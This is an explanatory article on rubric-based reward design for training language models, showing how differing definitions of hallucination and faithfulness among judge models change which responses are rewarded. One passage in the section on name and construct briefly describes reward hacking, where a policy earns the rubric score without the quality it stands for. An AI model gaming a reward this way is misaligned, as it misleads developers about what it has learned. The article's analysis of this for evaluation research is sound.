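# Inconsistent definitions of faithfulness, attribution and hallucination in rubric-based training rewards

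## How a written criterion becomes a reward

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks that have no single correct answer. Developers write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good response. A second model scores responses against the rubric, and the score is the reward in training. Many rubrics include a criterion about truth or sourcing, such as "contains no hallucinations", "faithful to the document" or "claims are properly cited". Research groups define these phrases differently, so two rewards with the same label can rank the same answers differently.

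After a language model learns to predict text, developers adjust it in a stage called post-training. In the reinforcement-learning part of that stage, the model writes responses, each response receives a score, and an algorithm makes the model more likely to produce high-scoring kinds of response. In mathematics and programming, a short program can compute the score by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code against tests. No program can do this for a summary of a contract or a reply to a worried patient, so developers have commonly used a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. It returns one number without reasons, and Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rubrics as Rewards* that such models tend to overfit surface features such as length and formatting.

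A rubric breaks the single number into smaller judgments. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to educational measurement and sort rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark, an analytic rubric gives a mark for each of several qualities, and an atomic rubric gives a yes or no on each of many small points. Yes-or-no verdicts suit training because they are easy to add up, but Shan and Shao (2026) call them coarse in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*.

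### From verdicts to an update

Training starts from a prompt $x$. The policy, meaning the model in training, writes several different responses to it. A judge, usually another language model, takes each response and decides for every criterion whether the response meets it. Gunjal and colleagues write the reward for a response $\hat{y}$ as a weighted average:

$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

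Here $k$ is the number of criteria, $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets that criterion and 0 otherwise.

A reward of 0.7 may be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that many rubric-reward papers use, deals with this by comparing each response only with the others to the same prompt. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, restates the formula for the "advantage" of response $i$ in a group of $G$ responses with rewards $R_1, \ldots, R_G$:

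$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}$$

Each update makes the wording of a response more probable if the response has a positive advantage and less probable if it has a negative one. A limit on the size of each update keeps the policy from changing too fast.

Suppose a patient uploads the leaflet for ibuprofen and asks how to take it. Response A gives the right dose, warns about stomach bleeding, and adds that ibuprofen first went on sale in Britain in 1969, which is true but isn't in the leaflet. Response B gives the right dose but leaves out the warning, and adds nothing from outside the leaflet. The judge treats any claim that isn't in the leaflet as a hallucination.

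| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the dose in the leaflet | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Contains no hallucinations | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Warns about stomach bleeding | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward | | 7/10 = 0.7 | 8/10 = 0.8 |

The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so A has an advantage of −1 and B has an advantage of +1. Training therefore moves the policy towards B. If the judge instead counts only false statements as hallucinations, with the rubric's wording unchanged, A meets the second criterion and earns 1.0, while B stays at 0.8. The mean becomes 0.9 and the advantages swap signs, so training moves the policy towards A.

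With two responses, the division always gives plus or minus one, however small the gap between their scores. Groups used in training are larger and preserve more of the differences. *Rubrics as Rewards* uses 16 responses per prompt, *GLM-5* uses 32 in its reasoning stage, and *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses eight in its experiments.

The dose criterion had no influence on either update, despite its weight. Both responses met it, so it added 0.5 to both rewards, and subtracting the mean removed it. In a group of any size, a criterion contributes to the update only on prompts where some responses meet it and others do not. Two definitions of hallucination with very different wording can therefore train the same model if they split the sampled responses in the same way. Definitions that differ only by a small exemption can also push the policy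 in opposite directions, if that exemption often determines how its responses are judged.

### Rubrics as Rewards and its spread

Shan and Shao trace the use of written criteria in rewards back to Constitutional AI (2022), where a fixed set of general criteria, called a constitution, guided the feedback on every prompt. Gunjal and colleagues instead gave each prompt its own rubric and used the score, a weighted average, directly as the reward in GRPO. Yazdani and colleagues, among others, now aim to improve on that baseline.

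"Rubrics as Rewards" used about 20,000 prompts in medicine and as many in science. OpenAI models turned a reference answer for each prompt into a rubric averaging 7.5 items. Each item's label set its weight: 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for "pitfalls", the errors a response should avoid. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini. The main baseline was a policy trained on the judge's direct rating of each response from 1 to 10. The best rubric method beat this baseline by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Its lead was small over another baseline whose judge also saw the reference answer.

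GPT-4o-mini graded both the training responses and the HealthBench answers, so part of the HealthBench gain may reflect this judge's scoring biases. The multiple-choice effect is smaller, but it is firmer evidence because it hardly depends on a judge.

In the best variant, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating, which replaced the weighted sum. There was no written rule for trading one criterion against another. The weights mattered little anyway, since in a separate comparison on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, rubrics without importance labels led to a score of 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for rubrics with them.

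A fixed list of generic criteria used for every prompt, including "response contains correct information", did worse than rubrics written for each one. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to generic criteria missing what each prompt requires. Generic criteria may also do worse because they leave more for the judge to decide. One of the paper's sample medical items requires the response to recommend about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours, which a judge can check without further information. A judge applying "contains correct information" or "contains no hallucinations" has to work out which information counts and what to compare it with.

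By late 2026 the approach was common practice. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), a study of an open NVIDIA model with 120 billion parameters, describes reinforcement learning on verifiable or rubric-graded rewards as "now a standard stage of post-training", though it gives no separate share for rubrics. *RubricHub* (2026) offers about 110,000 prompts, each with its own rubric, across several domains. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on them scored 69.3 on HealthBench, above the 67.2 of OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. Shan and Shao list Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the production models whose developers report rubric-like criteria, but note that the documentation is often partial.

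GLM-5's training is only partly documented. Shan and Shao cite criteria for it such as creativity and coherence, but the developers used these to filter examples for an earlier stage of training, not as a reward. The later reinforcement-learning stage uses fixed rules and two kinds of reward model, and aims to reduce "factual inaccuracies" and "knowledge hallucinations". The developers list these errors separately, but their description of the stage gives no rule for telling them apart.

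### Name, construct and operational definition

Economists face a similar problem when they measure unemployment. "Unemployment" is the name. The construct, meaning the quality someone wants to measure, is roughly the number of people who want work and lack it. The operational definition is the rule a statistics office applies, including how it classifies a person who gave up looking last month. Two offices can use the same name and try to measure the same construct, but publish figures that aren't comparable because their operational definitions differ.

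A criterion in a rubric has the same three layers. "Contains no hallucinations" is a name. The construct might be that a response does not mislead its reader, or that it keeps to a document. The operational definition is whatever decides in practice which responses pass and which fail. Chen and colleagues list verifiability as a defining property of a rubric, meaning that different evaluators can apply a criterion independently and get the same result. Shan and Shao observe that criteria typically state what to evaluate but not how. In those cases, the judge model's interpretation becomes the operational definition, even if no one has examined it. Any gap between the name and the operational definition also gives the policy room for reward hacking, which means earning the score without the quality. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) describes a rubric used as a reward as "the proxy objective optimized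 by the policy".

An operational definition for a criterion of this family has to settle five matters.

The first is the unit that the judge examines. Suppose a response has ten sentences with two claims in each, and one of the twenty claims lacks support. The response scores 0 if the judge examines it as a whole, 0.9 if the judge examines each sentence, and 0.95 if the judge examines each claim.

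The judge compares the unit with a reference, which can be a document in the prompt, a short gold answer, a set of search results, or only the judge model's own knowledge of the world. Chen and colleagues separate criteria that a judge can check against the task itself from fact-checking against outside knowledge. A criterion labeled "no hallucinations" can fall in either class, and the label doesn't show which.

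A criterion may require the reference to support the unit, or only not to contradict it. The leaflet doesn't mention 1969, so a judge who requires support fails the sentence, while a judge who looks only for contradictions passes it. The choice can matter a good deal, because much of what a fluent model adds to a source is neither supported nor contradicted by it.

A rule may also exempt common knowledge, opinions, greetings, or a sum that the response works out from figures in the source. It must cover cases where the judge cannot tell whether a criterion is met. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for rubric grading, lets the judge return "cannot assess" and offers four ways to score that verdict: skip, zero, partial or fail. Suppose the judge cannot assess the hallucination criterion for response A. If the grader skips the criterion, dropping it from both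 the numerator and the denominator, A earns a perfect 7/7. If the grader counts it as zero, A earns 0.7.

The last step is to combine the verdicts. Within one criterion, twenty claim-level verdicts may be averaged or turned into an all-or-nothing result. With several judges, *Autorubric* can follow the majority, require unanimity or accept any single vote. Across criteria, Yazdani and colleagues point out that a weighted sum can give the same reward to different patterns of verdicts. In the ibuprofen rubric, a response that gives the dose but hallucinates and omits the warning scores 0.5, and so does one that omits the dose but includes the warning and doesn't hallucinate.

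A rubric must specify whether a verdict of "met" counts for or against an answer. Two sample pitfalls in *Rubrics as Rewards* both carry a weight of −1, but one describes an error ("does not mention the risks") and the other describes avoiding an error ("must not incorrectly assume"). A judge who answers "met" is therefore reporting a fault under the first item and the absence of one under the second. The training runs used positively phrased pitfalls with positive weights, which avoids the problem, but anyone who put the printed items and weights directly into the formula would penalise good answers on the second item.

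### Error and disagreement about definitions

Two judges may return different verdicts on response A because one made a mistake or because they apply different rules. In the first case, the leaflet must support every claim, but one judge overlooks the date 1969, which the leaflet doesn't mention, and passes the response. In the second case, both judges read everything correctly, but one requires support from the leaflet while the other checks facts about the world, so each verdict is correct under the rule that judge applied.

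Judges' mistakes and differences in definition need different remedies. A more capable judge, or a vote among several, can reduce mistakes, but a vote among judges with different definitions only selects the most common definition. The two problems also tend to affect training differently. Scattered mistakes add noise that partly averages out over thousands of prompts, whereas a difference in definition shifts the reward in the same direction each time it comes up. The distinction is not always clear, because mistakes can also be systematic. One practical test is to give both judges the same written rule, with its reference and exemptions stated explicitly, and measure how much they still disagree.

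Researchers usually report agreement with one of two statistics. Cohen's kappa, $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, measures how far two judges agree beyond chance, where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected if each judge gave verdicts at random at their own usual pass rate. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it can handle more than two judges, missing verdicts and graded scales. Both equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

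Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one verdict is rare, as a verdict of hallucination often is. If two judges each pass 95% of responses, they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so 91% actual agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.05.

Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade three AI research assistants against 931 criteria written by AI researchers. The two models agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, for a kappa of 0.53, and disagreed roughly twice as often on criteria that called for critical analysis as on criteria that called for enumeration. Gemini also scored all three systems higher than Claude did, giving OpenAI's 0.771 where Claude gave it 0.620. Random errors would not produce such a consistent difference. Either a looser reading of the criteria or a habit of crediting content that is not there would produce it, and kappa does not show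 which one occurred.

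## Hallucination: false statements or unsupported ones

A judge may use "hallucination" to mean either content that a given text does not support or content that is false about the world. In the ibuprofen example, the sentence about 1969 is true but isn't in the leaflet, so it is a hallucination only in the first sense.

"Hallucination" began with a positive meaning. *Confidently Nonsensical?* (Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues, 2024) traces the word to a paper from 2000 on sharpening low-resolution images, where it referred to generating new pixel values. Andrej Karpathy applied it to language models in a 2015 blog post about a network that invented web addresses. His example fits both senses of the word, because an invented address is false and no text supports it.

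The support sense suits summarization and similar tasks, where the system has a text to work from. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) takes the standard definition of hallucination to be text that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", whether or not the text is true. The survey counts a real person's phone number recited from training data as a hallucination because the number, though correct, is not in the input.

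Question answering often has no source document, and Ji and colleagues observe that researchers on that task mostly treated world knowledge as the source. This keeps the definition's wording but changes its meaning, since a claim that contradicts world knowledge is simply false. The meaning of "factuality" also varies. Joshua Maynez and colleagues, in a 2020 paper on summarization, measured it against world knowledge, while other researchers measured it against the input text, which makes it the same as faithfulness.

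### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations

Maynez and colleagues also divided hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic, a division that Ji and colleagues adopted in their survey. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. In the survey's example, an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, but the summary gives 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is content that the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as a claim that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine when the article mentions trials but not China.

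Extrinsic content can be true, and Ji and colleagues note that it can make a text more informative. Most researchers still treat it with caution because a reader cannot verify it from the source. The sentence about 1969 is a true extrinsic hallucination in this scheme, so a criterion that forbids all hallucinations penalises it as heavily as an invented side effect.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with the survey, including Ji, defines the two terms differently. It calls a hallucination extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the model's training data and intrinsic if it is inconsistent with the input. The intrinsic class includes content that the input merely fails to support, so the sentence about Chinese trials, a standard extrinsic example in 2022, fits the 2025 description of an intrinsic hallucination. Rates of "extrinsic hallucination" from the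 two schemes therefore measure different errors.

*HalluLens* treats a claim that is false about the world as a failure of factuality, not necessarily a hallucination. Bang and colleagues separate the two because factuality is judged against an outside authority on what is true, which can be controversial, whereas hallucination is judged against the training data and the input, which are fixed. They add that the remedies differ, since declining to answer when unsure reduces hallucination without adding knowledge, while retrieving documents adds knowledge.

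A drawback of this separation is that a claim doesn't count as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. This excludes a myth that many websites repeat, and also the leaked phone number that the 2022 survey counted as a hallucination. Judges also can't search most models' training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it, and they ask about invented things that no training data should contain. A reward criterion worded as "consistent with the training data" would need a similar substitute, which would become the operational definition.

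### How often researchers define the word

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, a large archive of research on language processing, for papers up to March 2024 and kept 103 that dealt substantially with hallucination. Of these, 44 defined the term, and only 29 followed an established framework. Since 87 of the papers measured hallucination, at least 43 did so without defining it.

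The audit found 31 different frameworks, meaning combinations of attributes such as contradicting the source, being factually wrong or sounding confident. Two papers that differ only in whether they mention a confident tone would count as two frameworks, so the figure probably overstates how many definitions conflict. The papers that relied on statistical scores, such as word overlap with a reference text, used 25 different ones.

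The same team surveyed practitioners and analysed 171 complete responses, about three-quarters of them from academia. The respondents' own definitions fell into 12 frameworks. Most were based on factual truth or faithfulness to the input, and fewer distinguished intrinsic from extrinsic hallucination. One of the survey's own questions combined the two main senses, describing hallucinated content as "factually incorrect or unrelated to the input".

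A later survey found definitions more often, though in a different sample. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) examined 64 evaluations in which people checked texts for hallucinations, and only five lacked a definition. Most evaluators compared the output with the source text and seven compared it with outside knowledge, while in 11 cases the reference was unclear. Nearly half of the evaluations concerned summarization, which helps explain why the source text was the most common reference. Only six evaluations gave annotators examples. Researchers were also generally vague about whether annotators should flag only contradictions or everything they could not verify, so even when they defined hallucination, the definition often did not settle whether a case like the 1969 sentence counts.

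### Two labeling rules

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, wrote the two senses as formal rules. Let $a$ be an answer, $C(a)$ the set of claims in it, and $R$ the reference answers supplied with the question. The expression $R \models c$ means that the reference answers support claim $c$, and $R \models \neg c$ means that they contradict it. $V(c)$ means that $c$ is specific enough to check, and $T(c)$ means that it is true. A label of 1 marks a hallucination.

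$$y_{\text{faith}} = 1 \iff R \not\models c \ \text{ for some } c \in C(a)$$

$$y_{\text{fact}} = 1 \iff \big(V(c) \text{ and not } T(c)\big) \ \text{ or } \ R \models \neg c, \ \text{ for some } c \in C(a)$$

The faithfulness formula (the support rule) flags an answer if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. The other formula (the factual rule) flags an answer only if the reference contradicts one of its claims or if a specific claim, such as a date or a name, is false. Under either rule, one such claim is enough to flag the whole answer.

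One question in their data is which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer is "Melbourne". The table shows both rules applied to four possible answers.

| Answer | Type | Support rule | Factual rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | Correct | 0 | 0 |
| Melbourne, the capital of Victoria | Correct, with a true addition | 1 | 0 |
| Melbourne, the capital of Queensland | Correct, with a false addition | 1 | 1 |
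| Sydney | Wrong | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only on the correct answer with a true addition. This follows from the formulas if the reference is accurate. An accurate reference cannot support a false claim or one it contradicts, so every answer that fails the factual rule also fails the support rule. An answer fails only the support rule when its unsupported claims are all true or too vague to check.

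### What changed when the criterion changed

To measure how much this difference matters, Valjakka and colleagues drew 300 questions from three public datasets: TriviaQA, HotpotQA (whose questions require combining facts) and TruthfulQA (whose questions invite common misconceptions). Three small open models each answered every question, producing 900 answers. A human annotator labeled all of them under the factual rule, checking the reference first, then Wikipedia or a web search if the reference did not settle a claim. A second annotator independently labeled 300 of the answers, and agreement between the two had a kappa of 0.81. The first annotator labeled 401 of the 900 answers as containing a hallucination.

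Seven judge models then labeled the same answers. The support prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or does not support, and barred the use of outside knowledge. The factual prompt limited hallucinations to contradictions and false specific details, and specified that a claim does not contradict the reference merely by being absent from it. The table shows each judge's kappa with the human annotator under the support prompt, then under the factual prompt.

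| Judge | Answers by Llama-3-8B | Answers by Gemma-2-9B | Answers by Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306 → 0.779 | 0.240 → 0.766 | 0.021 → 0.619 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.530 → 0.756 | 0.498 → 0.770 | 0.194 → 0.626 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.536 → 0.655 | 0.592 → 0.686 | 0.389 → 0.601 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.712 → 0.764 | 0.740 → 0.764 | 0.693 → 0.706 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.567 → 0.591 | 0.463 → 0.623 | 0.378 → 0.496 |
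| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.313 → 0.483 | 0.376 → 0.607 | 0.213 → 0.428 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.370 → 0.303 | 0.227 → 0.470 | 0.278 → 0.218 |

Agreement rose in 19 of the 21 combinations. On the answers by Llama-3-8B, GPT-5.4's kappa rose from 0.306 to 0.779 and its false alarms fell from 110 to 20. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa on those answers rose only from 0.712 to 0.764.

Llama-3-8B was the judge in both exceptions. It had passed a check of six simple cases with the factual prompt, but with the same prompt it missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations in Mistral-7B's answers. This may be because recognising a false detail takes knowledge of the world, which a small model may lack and the prompt did not supply.

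With the support prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of Mistral-7B's 300 answers, including 144 of the 147 that the annotator had passed. If a judge like this were used in a reward, it would fail almost every response in a group, so the criterion would cancel out of the update, as the dose criterion did in the ibuprofen example.

GPT-5.4 may have followed the support prompt correctly despite its low kappa. The references were short and the answers often added background, so a judge that follows the support rule literally should flag many correct answers. Valjakka and colleagues also tested an entailment model, a classifier trained to decide whether one text follows from another, which produced 155 false alarms and one miss on the answers by Llama-3-8B. Claude Opus 4.7, given the same support prompt as GPT-5.4, produced only 27 false alarms on those answers. It seems to have applied something close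 to the factual rule, despite the instruction to ignore outside knowledge. The study does not identify the cause. A developer who replaces one capable judge with another can therefore change the operational definition of hallucination without changing the rubric's text.

### Criterion, layout and added material

The factual prompt was longer than the support prompt and included a decision tree, so its advantage might have come from clearer instructions. To test this, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a support prompt with a decision tree and a factual prompt without one, and had GPT-5-mini label all 900 answers with each of the four prompts.

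| Criterion | Short prompt | Prompt with decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 0.409 | 0.305 |
| Factual | 0.714 | 0.739 |

Changing the criterion raised kappa by 0.305 in the short layout and by 0.434 in the longer one. Adding the decision tree made little difference to agreement under the factual prompt and reduced it under the support prompt. With the short factual prompt, most of the gain came from a two-sentence definition that ended, "Information absent from the reference is not a hallucination if it is true."

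The researchers also tested whether added material was causing the false alarms. They took 140 answers that both annotators had passed and had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, delete everything except the core answer, without rewriting any words. People checked the results and discarded two bad extractions. The remaining 138 answers shrank from an average of 48 words to 16. GPT-5-mini, using the support prompt, had wrongly flagged 52.9% of the full versions but flagged only 23.2% of the short ones. Forty-five answers went from flagged to passed, and four went from passed to flagged.

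Added material therefore caused much of the problem, but not all of it. Besides factual detail, this material included opening remarks about being a helpful AI and closing general advice, which a short reference answer does not support.

The factual prompt misses more hallucinations than the support prompt, which kappa does not show. In the short layout, the factual prompt missed 67 of the 401 hallucinations and gave 60 false alarms, while the support prompt missed only 13 but gave 266 false alarms. A false addition is nearly always unsupported too, so a judge applying the support rule rarely passes one, whereas a judge applying the factual rule has to know that the statement is false. If the same error rates held in training, the factual criterion would stop penalising most correct additions, but about one in six answers with a hallucination would pass it.

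The study's labels and references limit how far these numbers apply to rewards. The human labels follow only the factual rule, so a "false alarm" is a departure from that rule, and the labels can't show which judges apply the support rule well. The references were also short, and the two rules should differ most with short references because a full document would support more of what a good answer adds.

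A length limit cut off 258 of the answers mid-text, but even among complete answers, the judges agreed with the annotator less often as length increased. The three best judges under the factual prompt disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens (word fragments) and on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Many responses that developers grade with rubrics are longer than 96 tokens. The study measured only labels and did not train a model on them.

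### Hard cases

The two rules give different results for a true claim that is absent from the document, as the Melbourne example shows. Other cases reveal choices that are not obvious from either rule.

Suppose the dose is misprinted in the ibuprofen leaflet and a response repeats the error. The response passes the support rule but fails the factual formula, because the dose is a specific claim and it is false. Valjakka and colleagues' annotators might still have passed the response, because they checked outside sources only when the reference left a claim unresolved. A response that corrects the misprint contradicts the leaflet and so fails both rules. Read literally, the factual formula therefore fails any response that states a dose. Wrong references do occur in practice. Bang and colleagues found incorrect reference answers in TruthfulQA, one of the datasets in Valjakka and colleagues'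 study.

The user's question can settle such a case. In an example from *HalluLens*, a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers "Paris", which is true. *HalluLens* classes this as an intrinsic hallucination, reasonably, because the user asked about the document. The patient with the misprinted leaflet, however, asked how to take the drug, so a judge who penalises the correction is penalising the safer answer.

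The definitions disagree in a different way about outdated facts. Bang and colleagues describe a model whose training data ends in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. They classify this answer as a factual error rather than a hallucination because it matches the training data. Under the factual rule it is a hallucination, because Paris hosted the Games in 2024. Under the support rule the verdict depends on when the reference was written. With a reference answer from 2023, "Tokyo" would pass and "Paris" would fail.

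Definitions differ on whether a wrong guess is a hallucination when it is hedged, as in "perhaps Sydney, but I'm not sure". *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026), a benchmark of 827 Arabic questions, classes such an answer as an error but not a hallucination, because the model does not present it as fact. Valjakka and colleagues' factual prompt does count it as a hallucination, because its decision tree has the judge check for conflict with the reference before considering uncertainty. A bare "I am not sure" passes under that prompt, which leaves open how much credit a reward should give for declining to answer.

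Under Alansari and Luqman's rules, annotators pass a cautious answer, but they mark an answer as a hallucination if it includes a phrase such as "many people believe". They also pass a correct answer with a false addition, and record the false part separately as a partial hallucination. "Melbourne, the capital of Queensland" would therefore get the label "no hallucination", although it fails both of Valjakka and colleagues' rules. A reward that used only the main label would not penalise false additions to a correct answer.

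### Which rule suits which task

The support rule suits tasks in which people read the response instead of the source document, such as summarizing a contract or a patient's record. Readers usually can't tell which sentences come from the document, so even a true addition misleads them about its contents. Valjakka and colleagues accept support as a suitable target for summarization and for systems that answer from retrieved documents. Ji and colleagues report that researchers tolerate unsupported content less in summarization than in open conversation, where they also want the system to be engaging.

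For open questions with short reference answers, the factual rule is usually the right one. "Melbourne" identifies the correct answer but is not meant to list every true statement about the river, so a judge who applies the support rule to it rewards brevity as much as truth. To apply the factual rule, however, the judge needs enough knowledge, or access to a search tool, to recognise false details. If the judge has neither and a false statement would do serious harm, the support rule may be safer even for an open question, provided the reference is long enough to cover what a good answer needs.

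The training-data definition in *HalluLens* is more useful for diagnosis. The user gets a wrong answer whatever the cause, but this definition helps a developer find out whether the error came from missing or outdated information or from a failure to reproduce information the model had seen.

Some tasks need both rules. The patient with the leaflet needs correct medical advice and needs to know what the leaflet contains. A rubric can include one criterion that penalises false medical statements and another that penalises wrongly attributing statements to the leaflet. The sentence about 1969 passes both criteria unless the response attributes it to the leaflet.

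## Faithfulness: to a source or to the model's own reasoning

"Faithful" has two main meanings in research on language models. Source faithfulness, which the support rule tests, means that a supplied text supports everything in a response. Chain-of-thought faithfulness means that the reasoning a model writes before answering reflects what actually produced the answer. A response can have either quality without the other, and researchers define each in several ways.

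In an example from *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a summary that calls water odorless is true but unfaithful to a passage stating that water has a smell. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that making a model more factual can also make it less faithful to the text in its prompt.

The term "faithfulness" also varies in scope. *Luna* (2024), a hallucination detector, treats answer faithfulness, groundedness and attribution as synonyms for support. A frequently cited survey that Bang and colleagues discuss uses "faithfulness hallucination" more broadly, to include responses that contradict their own logic or don't follow the user's instructions.

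### Outside knowledge and harmless additions

An article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus mentions that he collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a model's summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. Only a reader who knows that Masters champions receive a green jacket will find support for this in the article. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, created a separate class for such sentences, called "Out-Dependent". With $D$ for the document, $E$ for knowledge of the world and $s$ for the sentence, the class requires that

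$$D \not\models s \quad \text{and} \quad (E \cup D) \models s$$

The document alone does not imply the sentence, but the document and outside knowledge together do.

Two graduate students labeled 2,044 sentences from model-written summaries under this scheme. About 74% were faithful, 15% were unfaithful and 9% were Out-Dependent. The error rate is therefore 15% if a guideline permits outside knowledge and 24% if it doesn't. The choice matters more for some models. Only 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful, but another 16% were Out-Dependent or ambiguous.

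The formula combines two cases that a reward designer may want to separate. The Masters sentence uses outside knowledge to interpret the article. The sentence about ibuprofen going on sale in 1969 is also Out-Dependent, but it uses nothing from the leaflet. A rule could reasonably allow the first and forbid the second.

Bao and colleagues sort additions by the harm they do. A "benign" hallucination is not supported by the passage, but it is supported by world knowledge, common sense or logic, and a reader would accept it. An "unwanted" one has no such justification, and a "questionable" one is one that people may disagree about. The 1969 sentence would probably be benign. This scheme uses "extrinsic" only for unwanted content that is not factual, a third meaning that differs from those in the 2022 survey and *HalluLens*.

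Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, applied these categories to 660 summaries by ten models. The table shows the percentage of summaries with a hallucination for four of the models, with each model's rank among the ten in brackets.

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | All three categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 (1) | 52.5 (1) | 65.6 (2) |
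| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.3 (2) | 54.1 (2) | 62.3 (1) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2 (4) | 62.3 (5) | 83.6 (7) |
| Phi-3-mini | 63.9 (7) | 73.8 (7) | 78.7 (5) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet does much better than Phi-3-mini if only unwanted content counts as hallucination, but worse if benign additions count too. Both models are old, and the hallucination rates are high because the researchers chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed. The reversal still shows how a rule about benign additions can change which of two answers a reward favours.

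A criterion that forgives harmless additions is hard to apply consistently. Agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.748 when they separated consistent summaries from unwanted hallucinations, but 0.58 when "questionable" was added as a third class. They had discussed their disagreements before these figures were calculated. In the first, independent round, agreement was sometimes as low as zero.

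People also use outside knowledge without noticing it. Ding and colleagues re-examined a summary that dated a Booker Prize shortlist to 2014. All the original annotators had passed it, although the article identified the year only as the prize's 46th. Model judges made the same kind of mistake, mostly labeling such sentences as faithful even when their prompt defined the Out-Dependent class.

### Inference from the source

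A faithful sentence can restate the source or follow from it. One article in Ding and colleagues' data reports that Eugene won the right to host the 2021 athletics world championships, and that Osaka's 2007 championships were "also awarded without a bidding process". A summary adds that Eugene's was not the first award made without bidding, which the article implies but never states. About 13% of all the sentences had this kind of implicit support. Ding and colleagues count 74% of the sentences as faithful, so a judge who accepts only restatement would fail more than one in six of those.

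*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) also accepts a valid deduction from the source as support, including one that combines facts from several passages, but does not accept outside knowledge. By contrast, Bao and colleagues' benign category includes statements supported by "logical reasoning", so an annotator could label a sound inference as a benign hallucination. *CogniBench* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) observes that benchmarks have concentrated on statements that rephrase the source and neglected those that draw inferences from it.

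An inference can also be "reasonable" without being "valid". If the ibuprofen leaflet warns that the medicine can cause dizziness, a response might advise the patient not to drive after taking it. The advice is sensible but does not follow logically from the warning. A judge who accepts only valid inferences would fail it, perhaps as what Pham and colleagues call an "overreaching claim", a conclusion stronger than its premises. Such a rule could discourage useful cautions in medical advice.

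### Incomplete, contradictory and false sources

Many definitions of source faithfulness assume that the source is sound. Ding and colleagues assume that the document doesn't conflict with world knowledge, and they removed passages that contradicted themselves, as did Bao and colleagues. Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024) instead built the *FaithEval* benchmark from defective sources. Every prompt includes an instruction to use only the context, and the expected behaviour depends on the defect.

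| Context | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | Commuting figures for 2015, with a question about 2009 | "Unknown" |
| Inconsistent | Two documents give different names for the tiger in *Life of Pi* | "Conflict" |
| Counterfactual | A passage presents wood as magnetic | The answer in the passage |

For the first two kinds of context, the prompt also includes instructions on when to answer "unknown" or "conflict". The scoring is stricter than the support rule. In the tiger example, each name has support in one of the documents, so an answer giving either name could pass the support rule, but only an answer reporting the conflict passes the scoring.

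The counterfactual part gives models credit for repeating a false answer from a passage. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of these science questions correctly without a passage, but when given one, it gave the passage's false answer only 47.5% of the time. Ming and colleagues count the failures to repeat the false answer as a lack of faithfulness. That is fair because the model was told to use only the context, but rewarding the same behaviour in a medical assistant would train it to repeat errors in its sources.

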